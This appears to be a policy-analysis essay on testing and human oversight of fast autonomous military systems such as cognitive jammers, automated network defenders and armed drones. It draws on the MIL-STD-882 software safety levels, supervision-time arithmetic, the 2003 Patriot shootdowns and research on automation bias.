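Some satellites and radars that warn of a nuclear attack also support non-nuclear military operations. A state that suddenly loses them may not know whether its opponent is trying to win a local battle or preparing a nuclear strike. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, analysed this risk in 2018 and called the overlap "entanglement".

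There is no public record of a cyberattack that disabled a nuclear command system, but past false alarms give some idea of what might happen. On 23 May 1967, a burst of radio noise from the Sun overwhelmed American early-warning radars in the far north. Commanders at first suspected Soviet jamming and prepared aircraft for launch, until space-weather forecasters explained that the Sun was the cause. In November 1979, data from a test scenario got into live American warning computers, which displayed a massive Soviet missile attack. Officers compared the display with the raw sensor data and dismissed the warning within minutes.

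Both alarms ended safely because people had time to check. If a jammer automatically attacked an early-warning radar, the other side would find a real attack when it checked, and automated responses on both sides could shorten the time for checking. The two cases show that people can misread interference, but they are old and involved different technology, so they don't indicate how likely that is today.

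More trials would only partly reduce this risk. Testers can check whether a jammer ever transmits on the frequencies of early-warning radars, and whether a cyber program recognises a network that supports nuclear forces, but they cannot recreate a foreign commander's state of mind during a crisis. A hard limit that keeps the weapon away from those systems is probably more useful than another thousand trials, provided the list of forbidden systems is accurate.

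### The Pentagon's safety standard

MIL-STD-882 is the American armed forces' standard for finding and reducing hazards in any kind of equipment. The current edition appears to be the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), known as MIL-STD-882E Change 1. A Department of the Air Force (2026) document from May still refers to the E edition. By 2024 a Pentagon working group had found 62 gaps in it and was considering an F edition, according to conference slides published by NDIA, a defence-industry association.

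The original text of the E edition of the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012) sets out the rules for software. For most equipment, safety staff combine the severity of a possible accident with its probability, but for software they replace probability with how much control the software has, because nobody can reliably estimate how often new software will fail.

Severity has four categories:

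- Catastrophic: could cause a death, permanent total disability, irreversible and significant environmental damage, or a loss of at least $10 million.
- Critical: could cause permanent partial disability, put at least three people in hospital, or cost $1 million to $10 million.
- Marginal: could cause an injury that costs someone a day's work, or a loss of $100,000 to $1 million.
- Negligible: anything smaller.

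Together, severity and control determine a number from 1 to 5, where 1 requires the most rigour:

| What the software controls | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Autonomous:** it acts, and nobody and nothing else can reliably step in before an accident | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| **Semi-autonomous:** it acts, but an independent safety mechanism has time to step in | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
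| **Redundant:** someone or something else must complete its command, and there are independent backups | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| **Influential:** it only supplies information for decisions | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| **No safety impact** | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At level 1, developers must analyse the software's requirements, architecture, detailed design and code, and test its safety in depth. Level 2 drops the code analysis, and level 3 also drops the analysis of the detailed design. Level 4 requires only safety-specific testing, and level 5 requires nothing further.

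A manager may leave this work unfinished but must record the gap as a risk. At level 1 the gap counts as a high risk, and the manager must either pay for the missing work or ask the responsible official to formally accept the risk.

Change 1 matters for spillover because it added a definition of civilian harm that covers deaths, injuries and damage to civilian property. According to Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, the definition also covers harm to essential services as far as practicable. Hales's slides list no change to the software tables.

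### Applying the standard to four weapons

The standard doesn't classify particular weapons, and a real programme could defend different choices from these:

| System | Accident to prevent | Severity | Control | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-protection jammer that can reach civilian frequencies | An airliner loses navigation during an approach | Catastrophic | Autonomous | 1 |
| Network defender on office computers | Lost work worth $500,000 | Marginal | Autonomous | 3 |
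| The same defender on a hospital network | A patient dies after a machine goes offline | Catastrophic | Autonomous | 1 |
| Offensive program that nobody can recall | It spreads to a hospital | Catastrophic | Autonomous | 1 |
| Armed drone that fires by itself | It kills civilians | Catastrophic | Autonomous | 1 |
| Armed drone that needs approval for each strike, with independent backups | It kills civilians | Catastrophic | Redundant | 2 |

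Each of the three positions gets some support. The jammer, the offensive program and the drone that fires by itself all need level 1, as people who favour equal testing would expect. They also need more analysis than the drone that fires only with human approval, because nobody can step in. The defender on office computers needs less than any of the weapons.

Adding a runtime monitor to the jammer might make it semi-autonomous, but the table would still put it at level 1, because a death is possible. A permanent hardware filter that blocks civilian frequencies could remove that hazard by making the jammer physically unable to cause the accident. The level would then depend on the remaining hazards.

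This kind of solution ranks high in the standard's order of preference. Design changes that remove a hazard come first, followed by other design changes, protective devices, warnings, and finally procedures and training. The notice to pilots in New Mexico was a warning, one of the weaker protections on this list.

The standard has some weaknesses for fast weapons. The levels in the software table do not depend on how many decisions a system makes, so a program that acts ten times an hour gets the same level as one that acts 360,000 times. The standard also has no severity category for starting a wider war. A developer would have to express that danger as possible deaths, which would put it in the top category, but testers would still not know what to measure.

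Code analysis, the main addition at Level 1, is less useful for a cognitive jammer. A neural network's code mostly describes how to multiply and add numbers, while the jammer's behaviour depends on the values it learned in training. A team could inspect every line of code and still not know how the jammer would respond to an unfamiliar radar.

The standard is about preventing accidents, which is only part of what people mean by testing. A jammer that never harms a bystander could meet the standard and still fail to stop a missile, so operational testers have to assess effectiveness separately.

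### The 2025 CNAS report

CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025), which covers testing of military AI in general, recommends that the Pentagon choose which systems get special attention based on the features that make them hard to test and maintain, instead of trying to agree on a definition of AI. That suits electronic warfare, where a jammer with a fixed library and one that learns in flight may have the same name and look identical from outside. It also recommends that contracts require companies to disclose which parts of a system use AI in ways that raise new problems, so that testers aren't surprised by "hidden AI".

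CNAS also recommends that developers and testers share validated simulations, including models of enemy equipment, so that each programme doesn't build its own. It wants operators to work with developers from early on. Wallin gave the example of DARPA's air-combat program, which beat a human pilot in simulation. When DARPA put it in a real aircraft, the safety pilots kept switching it off because of the same unusual manoeuvres that had impressed its developers. Crews can't watch a jammer's decisions as they can an aircraft's manoeuvres, so its developers would need to show them recordings instead.

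CNAS suggests revising the safety rules for tests because the failure of an uncrewed system does not endanger a crew. This could make testing quicker. It is reasonable for a jammer in an anechoic chamber but riskier for a cyber program, as the July 2026 tests that reached real organisations showed.

### Competition with China

At the report's launch, Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, warned against using the race with China as a reason to rush. He argued that if the armed forces field a system as fast as possible because they fear losing, they may discover in battle that it does not work as intended, while the enemy is trying to counter it. His argument is strong for jammers, because an opponent can exploit a weakness just by changing a signal.

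Michèle Flournoy, Avril Haines and Gabrielle Chefitz had gone further in 2020, when they argued that better testing would speed up deployment. Flournoy was a former under secretary of defense, and Haines was a former deputy national security adviser to President Obama. According to CSET's *Building Trust Through Testing*, they reasoned that commanders will not use AI they don't trust, and that good testing builds that trust. CSET's *Former national security leaders want DOD to work more collaboratively* reports that their proposals included new kinds of test teams and ways for Congress to help pay for test tools.

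The argument is persuasive for weapons that a commander can choose to leave switched off. Trust is less clearly the main obstacle for a self-protection jammer, since a crew facing a missile will probably use whatever it has. The better reason to test a jammer is to show the crew beforehand which threats it can't handle, so that the crew can avoid them.

Shanahan accepted that wartime testing would have to be faster, with updates arriving within hours or days. He suggested training specialists to test AI in frontline units, so that not every update would have to go back to a central facility. A squadron could plausibly use a portable bench to check that a new version still recognises known radars and stays off protected frequencies. Testing how the jammer learns would be much harder, because the unit would need a closed-loop radar simulator.

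## Where can human judgment enter when decisions take milliseconds?

Nobody can approve a jammer's individual pulses, but people can decide beforehand what it may jam, where and for how long. They can also stop it while it is running or change it afterwards. The same is true of programs that defend or attack computer networks. How much control this gives depends largely on how much damage a system can do before somebody stops it. Designers can calculate and limit that damage.

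### Why nobody can approve each action

If a system takes 100 actions a second and a person needs two seconds to approve each one, keeping up would take 200 people working without a pause. With only one approver, the queue would grow by 99.5 requests every second, and most requests would be out of date by the time anyone read them.

Hurried approval also involves little judgment. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) quotes an American delegation to the United Nations talks as arguing that an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve strikes exercises little judgment, if any, and that people can exercise judgment through automation. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, similarly told a congressional commission in September 2026 that an approval button does not by itself demonstrate control. She questioned whether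 someone supervising several systems could recognise a wrong recommendation in time, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). Both were talking about strikes, which leave people far more time than a radar pulse does.

### Before use: setting the limits

People can do so little after activating these weapons that they have to make most decisions beforehand. In a monograph for the US Army War College, Deveraux (2026) urges the Pentagon to define appropriate judgment for the whole engagement rather than fixate on what an operator can do after activating a lethal autonomous weapon. The research organisation CNA (2018) likewise concluded that human control is most effective when it covers the entire targeting process.

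A commander's order might set limits like these:

| Limit | Jammer | Program that attacks a network |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | Two named air-defence radars | One supply-planning server |
| Frequencies or networks | 9.0–9.4 GHz, except protected channels | Addresses belonging to one headquarters |
| Effects | False targets, but no barrage jamming | Delay messages, but delete nothing |
| Place | Only while the aircraft is inside a set area at sea | Only machines whose settings match the target's |
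| Duration | 40 minutes | Six days |

The wording of the target limit can change a weapon's legal category. The Department of Defense calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it engages only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected, and a type of equipment does not count as a specific group. A jammer limited to two radars that the operator selected would be semi-autonomous, while one that may jam any radar of a given model would be autonomous.

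Targets can also change after the commander has approved them. Tan imagines a drone swarm sent against a particular formation of tanks, which scatters before the swarm arrives. It is unclear whether the swarm may then hunt for the individual tanks, or how far the commander would be responsible if it did so unlawfully. The same question arises with mobile radars, which can drive away. The simplest answer is for the permission to expire when the intelligence behind it is likely to be out of date.

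Some of these limits are easier to enforce than others. A jammer can measure its own frequency and running time, so a runtime monitor can enforce both precisely. The monitor can also keep the jammer silent outside the permitted area, but signals sent from inside the area will still travel past the boundary.

### During use: the supervision limit

Once the system is running, harm builds up until a supervisor's stop takes effect. If r is the number of harmful actions a second, the total before the stop is:

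H = r × (t_notice + t_decide + t_act)

The last term includes any delay before the command reaches the system. Suppose a fault makes all of a system's 100 actions a second harmful. The supervisor notices after one second, decides in two and needs one more to act. The system takes 100 × 4 = 400 harmful actions before it stops. A subtler fault can cause just as many. If only one action in 20 is harmful but the supervisor needs 80 seconds to stop the system, the total is again 400.

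Four seconds is an optimistic estimate. In the experiment described in the first section, people needed 7 to 20 seconds just to grasp the layout of a traffic scene. A jammer's supervisor may also be unable to see that it is interfering with someone else's receiver. In the New Mexico case, about a minute passed between the pilots' report that they had lost GPS and the controller's request to stop the jamming, enough time for a system taking 100 actions a second to take about 6,000.

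The formula gives a way to check whether a weapon fits the American definition of an operator-supervised system. The operator must be able to terminate an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". Let T be the total time to stop, d the damage from each harmful action, and D the smallest amount of damage that is unacceptable. The system qualifies only if:

r × T × d < D

Suppose a commander regards 50 wrongly blocked connections as unacceptable. At 100 actions a second, the operator would have to stop the system in less than half a second. If stopping it takes four seconds, the system can perform at most 12 actions a second, or 48 before it stops.

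A weapon with a stop button may therefore still not meet the definition. The Department of Defense gives no figure for unacceptable damage, so someone has to choose one before designers can show that a system qualifies. The definition also requires the stop to work if the weapon fails. A switch that cuts power to a jammer's transmitter would meet this requirement, but a command sent through the jammer's own software might not.

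Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that this kind of human supervision fails under realistic conditions. The advocacy group blames short decision times, the difference in speed between people and machines, and automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Even if that is too pessimistic, it is a good reason to design systems so that the damage stays tolerable when the supervisor is slow or misses the fault.

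### Keeping some decisions slow

Designers can still require human approval for rare, serious actions that can wait. A jammer might choose its own pulses but need the crew's permission for barrage jamming on a band that friendly forces also use. A network defender might isolate office computers freely but need permission to disconnect an air-defence computer. Tan gives the example of the Altius drone. Its maker says it can carry out a whole mission under supervision, but in practice an operator reportedly still decides whether to engage each target.

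The number of approval requests has to stay low. If each takes 30 seconds to consider, ten an hour occupy the approver for five minutes. Two hundred an hour would take 100 minutes, so the approver would start approving them reflexively.

The Cove, the Australian Army's website for professional discussion, published suggestions in 2026 for strikes that a commander has 90 seconds to authorise. The operator would state the recommendation, the software's confidence, the model that produced it and any doubts about its data, and the commander would acknowledge each point aloud. Above a set level of expected harm, a second officer would also have to agree within a fixed time limit. The suggestions are meant for units to try and come without test results, but they would suit a network defender's slow decisions well enough.

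### Rate limits, expiry and reversible effects

A rate limit reduces r. If the system in the example can take only 10 actions a second instead of 100, it takes 40 harmful actions in four seconds instead of 400.

The limit has to count the right kind of action, though. A jammer that could answer only 10 pulses a second would be useless against a radar that sends 1,000. Its designers could let it answer every pulse from a radar it is already jamming, but limit how often it starts jamming a new transmitter. An enemy who knew about the limit could use it up by switching on decoy transmitters.

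Giving a weapon permission that expires automatically limits the damage when no stop command arrives, perhaps because the weapon's jamming has blocked the operator's radio link. If the weapon takes at most r actions a second and its permission lasts E seconds, it can take at most r × E harmful actions, however long the supervisor takes to respond. At 10 actions a second, a one-minute permission allows no more than 600. A total limit of 100 actions would be stricter. A person should have to renew the permission, because a faulty system could otherwise keep renewing its own.

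Stuxnet, a program discovered in 2010 that sabotaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant, had several such limits. An infected USB stick could pass it to only three computers, and it was due to stop spreading on 24 June 2012. It activated its sabotage code only on equipment that closely matched the plant's. The limit on effects seems to have worked, since there are no confirmed reports of similar sabotage elsewhere. The limits on spread were much less successful. By September 2010 the security company Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, roughly 40% of them outside Iran, and the expiry date came about two years after outsiders discovered the program.

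Reversible effects reduce d, the damage from each action. Suppose a defender wrongly acts against 40 computers. If it isolates them and an analyst reconnects each one after five minutes, the organisation loses 200 minutes of computer time. If it wipes them and each takes three hours to rebuild, the loss is 7,200 minutes, plus any data without a backup. Reversibility does not help if the effect harms somebody before it ends.

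### After use: logs and reprogramming

People can review a fast system's decisions afterwards at their own pace, provided the logs record what the system detected, how it interpreted the signal, what it did and which limits were in force. The Cove recommends a review record for every AI-suggested strike. Units would pass these records upwards so that commanders could revise doctrine.

A system that takes 100 actions a second completes 360,000 in an hour, far too many for people to write such a record for each one. Reviewers could check a random sample instead. A sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one example of a fault that affects 1% of actions (1 − 0.99^300), but only a 3% chance if the fault affects one action in 10,000. Software therefore also needs to flag suspicious cases, such as transmissions close to a protected frequency or a radar that the jammer identified in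 two different ways.

By the earlier estimate, retraining a jammer and rerunning its stored tests takes about eight days. If the squadron reviews its logs once a week, a fault that first appears just after a review could last 15 days. Tightening the jammer's limits is much quicker. A unit that finds interference on one frequency could remove that frequency from the permitted list the same evening and retrain the jammer later.

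Before a weapon is fielded, senior reviewers have to verify that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. Most jammers are exempt from that review, so no senior official has to make that judgment about them.

### "Appropriate judgment" and "meaningful control"

American policy requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to Firlej and Taeihagh, the United States avoids the word "control" because it could suggest that a weapon must depend on constant human input. Tan notes that the United States described the policy's wording in 2016 as deliberately vague, because the right level of judgment varies with the environment. NATO also refers to appropriate judgment.

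Many other governments prefer "meaningful human control". The Cove reports that 42 states supported it in a joint statement to the United Nations expert group in September 2025. Britain uses both kinds of language. JSP 936 calls for "appropriate human oversight", while the Ministry of Defence's wider policy refers to meaningful human control through involvement that suits the context.

Supporters of meaningful human control do not share a single definition of it. Cook's *Taming Killer Robots* proposes judging compliance by time, geography and discernment. In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross called for a ban on weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and for limits on the targets, duration, area and scale of others. It also said people must be able to intervene in time.

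The American standard requires an informed decision to use a jammer, realistic tests, trained operators, and clear procedures for switching it on and off, but nobody has to watch it continuously. Under the Red Cross's version of human control, the commander would also have to be able to predict the jammer's effects, and somebody would need a way to stop it in time. A jammer with a fixed library, working for 40 minutes in a small area, could probably meet both standards. One that learns in flight might meet the American standard if its test results were good enough, but would have trouble meeting the Red Cross's because its effects would be hard to predict.

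Most cyber tools fall outside both the American directive and the United Nations expert group's definition, so neither standard clearly applies to them. If governments extended the standards to these tools, the American one would require the people who launch an attacking program to understand its likely effects and to have training and test results that support their decision. Meaningful human control would probably also require them to limit where the program could spread and to keep a way to stop it, though stopping it may be impossible on a network with no outside link.

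CSIS proposes broadening the American definition of an autonomous weapon to include software that selects targets and directs other weapons. The broader definition might cover a cyber program that destroys equipment, but probably not one that isolates computers on its owner's network.

In *Remarks to UN on Autonomous Weapons*, Scharre (2017) told diplomats that the exact term for human involvement matters less than understanding why people should be involved. That seems right for these systems, since a developer learns more from a maximum stopping time and a list of forbidden targets than from any such term.

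### If the operator cannot foresee what the system will do

A commander may set a frequency range and a time limit without knowing what a cognitive jammer will do within them. Critics can reasonably call this control nominal, since the commander has approved a set of possible actions that nobody has examined. The objection is strongest for systems that learn in use. Lundgren and Wood think such systems almost certainly cannot undergo the testing they would need before a military could permissibly field them.

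One reply is that commanders seldom foresee every action even of ordinary weapons or human subordinates. An officer who sends out a patrol does not know each turn it will take, but does need to know the worst that could plausibly happen. Independently enforced limits can make the worst case predictable even if the individual choices are not. Firlej and Taeihagh offer a second reply by distinguishing direct control, such as the ability to override a machine, from indirect control, which rests on justified trust in its performance. A commander has some basis for relying on a jammer that has behaved well in varied and realistic tests.

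The comparison with a patrol is limited because soldiers understand what an order is for and can refuse an unlawful one. A jammer can stay within its frequency limit and still block an unlisted friendly radio on the same frequency. Testing also gives little basis for trust in situations that testers could not reproduce, such as an encounter with an unfamiliar radar.

The replies work if the limits cover the consequences that matter and the commander can describe the worst outcome they permit. A jammer with modest power over open sea may well meet both conditions. A program that copies itself through unknown networks probably does not, because the commander cannot say what harm it might do without knowing which systems are connected. Freezing a learning system's behaviour during each mission would help in both cases, but the system could not adapt during the mission.

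### Who answers for errors?

Under international law, a state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even if no individual is to blame. Holding a person responsible is harder. The directive requires the people who authorise, direct or operate an autonomous weapon to use appropriate care and follow the law of war. Commanders must also use the weapon in ways consistent with its design and testing. If testers approved a jammer only for use over the ocean and a commander switches it on beside an airport, the commander is clearly at fault.

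The case is less clear if everyone followed the rules and the jammer still did something unexpected. Additional Protocol I makes commanders responsible for breaches by subordinates that they knew about, or should have known about, and did not try to prevent. The Cove treats this as the legal basis for accountability, but points out that commanders may have to answer for advice from software they did not build or review and cannot fully audit. The rule also assumes that a human subordinate broke the law. War crimes generally require some form of intent or knowledge, so an honest mistake with an unpredictable weapon may leave nobody criminally liable, which philosophers call a responsibility gap.

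Suing the manufacturer is difficult too. Since 1988, American courts have largely protected military contractors from claims over a faulty design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew about.

The armed forces can narrow the gap by assigning responsibility before a mission. The commander would answer for the limits they set, the developer for whether the system enforces them, and the official who approved fielding for any known gaps in testing. The operator should answer only for harm that they had the time and information to prevent. In the example of 400 harmful actions, an operator who stopped the system in the expected four seconds did the job properly, and an investigation should look at whoever accepted that rate and stopping time. If responsibility isn't assigned in advance, the operator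 is the easiest person to blame, and the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in that position a "moral crumple zone".

Outside scrutiny would also help. NOTUS reports that the Senate's proposed rules would require the Pentagon to tell Congress about incidents involving autonomous weapons. The White House memorandum of June 2026 holds commanders accountable for AI at every level, but that passage is about free speech, surveillance and civil liberties rather than weapon errors in general.

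### Two worked designs

The numbers in these designs are invented. The jammer protects an aircraft off an enemy coast, and the defender guards a headquarters with 2,000 computers, 40 of them essential.

| | Jammer | Network defender |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed without approval | Jam three types of radar on listed frequencies, for 90 minutes in one area | Isolate any office computer |
| Needs approval | Barrage jamming | Isolating an essential computer |
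| Never allowed | Transmitting on protected frequencies | Wiping a computer |
| Rate limit | One new engagement a second | One computer every six seconds |
| Expiry | Each engagement ends after 20 seconds | Each isolation ends after 15 minutes |
| Total before a person must renew | 20 engagements | 50 isolations |
| Stop | Switch that cuts the transmitter's power | Separate control that blocks further isolations and reconnects computers |
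| Review | After every flight | Every day |

Suppose the jammer starts to mistake friendly transmitters for enemy radars, and the crew stops it after four seconds. It will have jammed four transmitters, for four, three, two and one seconds, or 10 seconds of interference in total. If the crew never notices, the allowance of 20 engagements limits the total to 400 seconds. The commander has to decide before the flight whether that much interference is acceptable.

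The allowance also restricts useful jamming. To jam the same radar for more than 20 seconds, the jammer has to identify it again and use another engagement. One persistent radar would use up the allowance in less than seven minutes, and five at once would do so in 80 seconds, when the crew is busiest. A commander might accept 100 engagements in wartime, which would raise the worst case to 2,000 seconds of interference. When the allowance runs out, the jammer could use tested responses from its library instead of going silent, but only against radars that the crew has selected, so that these responses would not depend on the identification that may have failed.

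People have more time to intervene with the network defender. If an analyst needs four minutes to notice a run of false alarms, investigate and stop the program, the program will have isolated 40 office computers. If nobody intervenes, it stops at 50, and the headquarters loses at most 12.5 hours of computer time (50 × 15 minutes). The essential computers stay connected throughout.

These limits can weaken the defense during a real attack. The defensive program can isolate the first infected computer immediately, even if an intruder needs only 27 seconds to reach a second. But a program that can isolate 10 computers would not keep up with a worm that infects 100 a minute. An analyst could approve cutting the links between whole sections of the network, which is faster but disconnects many healthy computers. The 15-minute expiry is also dangerous because it may reconnect a computer that the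 intruder still controls. The commander might therefore allow automatic reconnection on ordinary days and suspend it once analysts have confirmed an intrusion.

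## Can operators really intervene, and how is that tested?

In the invented designs above, a crew stops a faulty jammer in four seconds and an analyst stops a faulty network defender in four minutes. Little public evidence shows whether real operators could match those times. The best-documented record comes from the Patriot, an older American missile system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriots destroyed two allied aircraft and killed three airmen, although people were supervising the system both times.

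### The Tornado, 22 March 2003

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) describes a British Tornado that was returning from Iraq and had just begun its descent towards an air base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles picked it up on radar. The system's computer classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The stored criteria for that class were very broad because they covered the many such missiles available worldwide, and a descending jet could meet them. The crew's screen showed a missile coming straight at them.

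The battery then sent a coded radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The Tornado did not answer because its equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it.

The crew had about one minute to decide. FlightGlobal reports that they were monitoring up to 50 tracks and that the unit had successfully engaged a ballistic missile the day before. The crew followed their rules for self-defence and fired at the aircraft, killing both men on board. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

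The British board of inquiry named several contributory factors, including the classification criteria, the rules of engagement, a fault in the Tornado and the planning of aircraft routes, and it criticised the crew's training. The Army taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and gave this crew little practice at identifying false alarms. The battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of the surrounding air traffic. US Central Command's investigation focused more on the aircraft. It concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" after the transponder failed, and found no negligence, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British list is more useful to testers, because a realistic trial could have exposed the broad criteria and the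 weak training before the war.

### The F/A-18, 2 April 2003

After a Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of air-defence systems, explains that a Patriot in semi-automatic mode fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley reports that commanders left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until somebody made a launcher ready.

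Electromagnetic interference then produced a false track, which the system reported as a ballistic missile. The officer in charge at the battalion's command post, who only wanted to prepare, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." In automatic mode, the first available launcher fired at once. The missile's seeker looked for a ballistic missile, found none, and locked on to a US Navy F/A-18.

Central Command's summary, as reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), instead describes two batteries and a command centre that all mistook the aircraft itself for a missile. Each report made the other operators more confident, and the centre ordered the launch of two missiles. The public accounts disagree about whether anyone meant to fire. If Hawley is right, a safeguard meant to add human control turned an order to prepare into an order to shoot.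 Central Command's account would mean that three sets of operators provided much less than three independent checks.

They also disagree about blame. Hawley writes that an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for failing to abort the missile in flight, a judgment he considered hindsight. Central Command said no disciplinary action was warranted.

### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

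The Defense Science Board (2005) judged Patriot's defence against missiles a substantial success. The system engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened its assigned areas, and none caused any damage. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, or more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft, which is only one in 20,500 flights but 18% of its 11 engagements. The same base-rate problem affects automatic network defenders.

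The board found that the Patriot's largely automatic operation, suited to heavy missile attacks, was a poor match for such crowded skies. It called for more operator control, which would require changes to the software, displays and training. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* lists satellite radios and better classification software among the improvements that followed. Hawley acknowledges that crews now practise situations like those of 2003 and learn to question the system's classifications, but wrote in 2017 that similar errors still occurred in operational tests, especially when events departed from the script.

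Friendly fire of this kind still happens. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 from the aircraft carrier it was escorting. Seck reports in *Five minutes of chaos* that commanders saw the mistake coming too late to prevent it.

### How much does a Patriot resemble a jammer?

A Patriot and a self-protection jammer both compare signals with stored criteria and show the crew a conclusion rather than the evidence behind it. Both also operate mostly among friendly or neutral traffic. A jammer's crew would probably see even less than the Patriot crews did, because the harm happens in somebody else's receiver.

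The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute to make one decision, while a jammer's crew can only interrupt a stream of actions that has already begun. A few seconds of mistaken jamming may do no harm, though. An autonomous network defender is closer to a Patriot in timing, but its mistakes are usually easier to reverse.

The 2003 shootdowns are good evidence of how supervision can fail, but not of how often a jammer's crew or a network analyst would fail, which has to be measured in experiments.

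### Following wrong advice

In the most relevant recent experiment on trust, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave 236 future Army officers at the US Military Academy at West Point 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly, using the shape of its wings and tail. The cadets then received advice, described as coming from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answers. Some of the advice was wrong. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 civilians of similar age and education from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022.

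In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials and civilians in 9.0%. Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, after adjustment for differences between the groups.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. That probably overstates their distrust. The analysis covers 516 cadet trials, which is about the total number of easy rounds with AI advice, so it seems to count cadets as rejecting advice even when they kept an answer the AI had just confirmed. Still, people do sometimes reject correct information from a machine. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after the ship's combat system had correctly identified it as civilian.

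Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when told that the adviser had been tested extensively, but in only 4.6% when told that testing was still under way. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as well-calibrated trust. But they had assigned correct and incorrect advice at random, so what cadets heard about testing didn't indicate whether the advice was right. A crew told that its jammer has passed its tests might likewise trust it more, even against a radar that the tests didn't include.

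Over-reliance is often weaker when specialists do their own jobs, but it still occurs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reports strong effects mainly in studies of people who had no stake in the task or knew little about it. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts made 560 assessments of tissue samples with AI help, and in 38 (about 7%) wrong AI advice led them to abandon a correct judgment. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), over-reliance also appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. Results from students or doctors are therefore a poor substitute for testing the crew that will use the weapon, at the controls they will use.

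### Lapses of attention and slow recovery

Supervisors also have to notice that something is wrong. In an experiment published in 1948, people watched a simulated radar display for rare signals, and their detection rate fell markedly within the first half hour, as *Wearable Sensor Fusion for Psychophysiological Arousal Recognition in Air Traffic Control* recounts. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of the research since then, explains that a falling detection rate can mean that people have become worse at telling signals from background or more reluctant to report them. Better displays might help with poor discrimination but do little for reluctance. To tell the two apart, testers have to count false alarms as well as detections.

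A supervisor who notices a fault still has to take over. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, had 204 people control simulated air traffic for three half-hour sessions. For half of them, software highlighted pairs of aircraft that might come too close, and the person decided what to do. For the rest, the software separated the aircraft by itself, but it failed without warning on six of 30 conflicts, and the participants had to step in.

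Participants with the more automatic system took an average of 12.1 seconds longer to fix the conflicts it missed. They did not overlook significantly more of these conflicts, and they raised fewer false alarms. Participants were also less likely to catch a failure after reporting more workload or fatigue than usual for them. They were mostly students, and their automation failed far more often than a fielded weapon should. Operators of a system that almost never fails might well be even slower. A 12-second delay would matter little to an analyst with 29 minutes, but a weapon taking 100 harmful actions a second would take another 1,200 in that time.

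Attentive people can also miss errors in complicated systems. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) reports a series of laboratory experiments in which the human member of a team with AI agents detected only 12% to 26% of the errors that the subordinate agents introduced. Other agents caught some of the rest.

### An assumption that testers seldom check

*Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI* (Helmer, Boardman and colleagues, 2024) argues that many military systems depend on a person to correct the machine's errors, but that testers generally do not check whether people can do it. Testers also often ignore cases where a person overrules a machine that was right. The paper summarises a conference session and gives no count of programmes, so it is expert testimony rather than a survey, but its account fits the Patriot record well.

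Its central example is a system whose AI is 95% reliable but hard to correct, which may do worse overall than a 90% reliable one that works well with its operator. A little arithmetic shows how. Let a be the share of decisions the machine gets right, c the share of its errors that the operator corrects, and w the share of its correct decisions that the operator wrongly overrules. The share of final decisions that are right is:

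R = a × (1 − w) + (1 − a) × c

If operators of the 95% system correct 20% of its errors and wrongly overrule 2% of its good decisions, R is 94.1%, slightly worse than the software alone. If operators of the 90% system correct 70% of its errors and wrongly overrule 1% of its good decisions, R is 96.1%. A test of the software alone would rank the 95% system higher, even though the 90% system does better with its operators. The formula applies to decisions that wait for a person, such as disconnecting an essential computer. A jammer's pulses don't wait, so the relevant measure for them is how soon the crew stops a run of errors.

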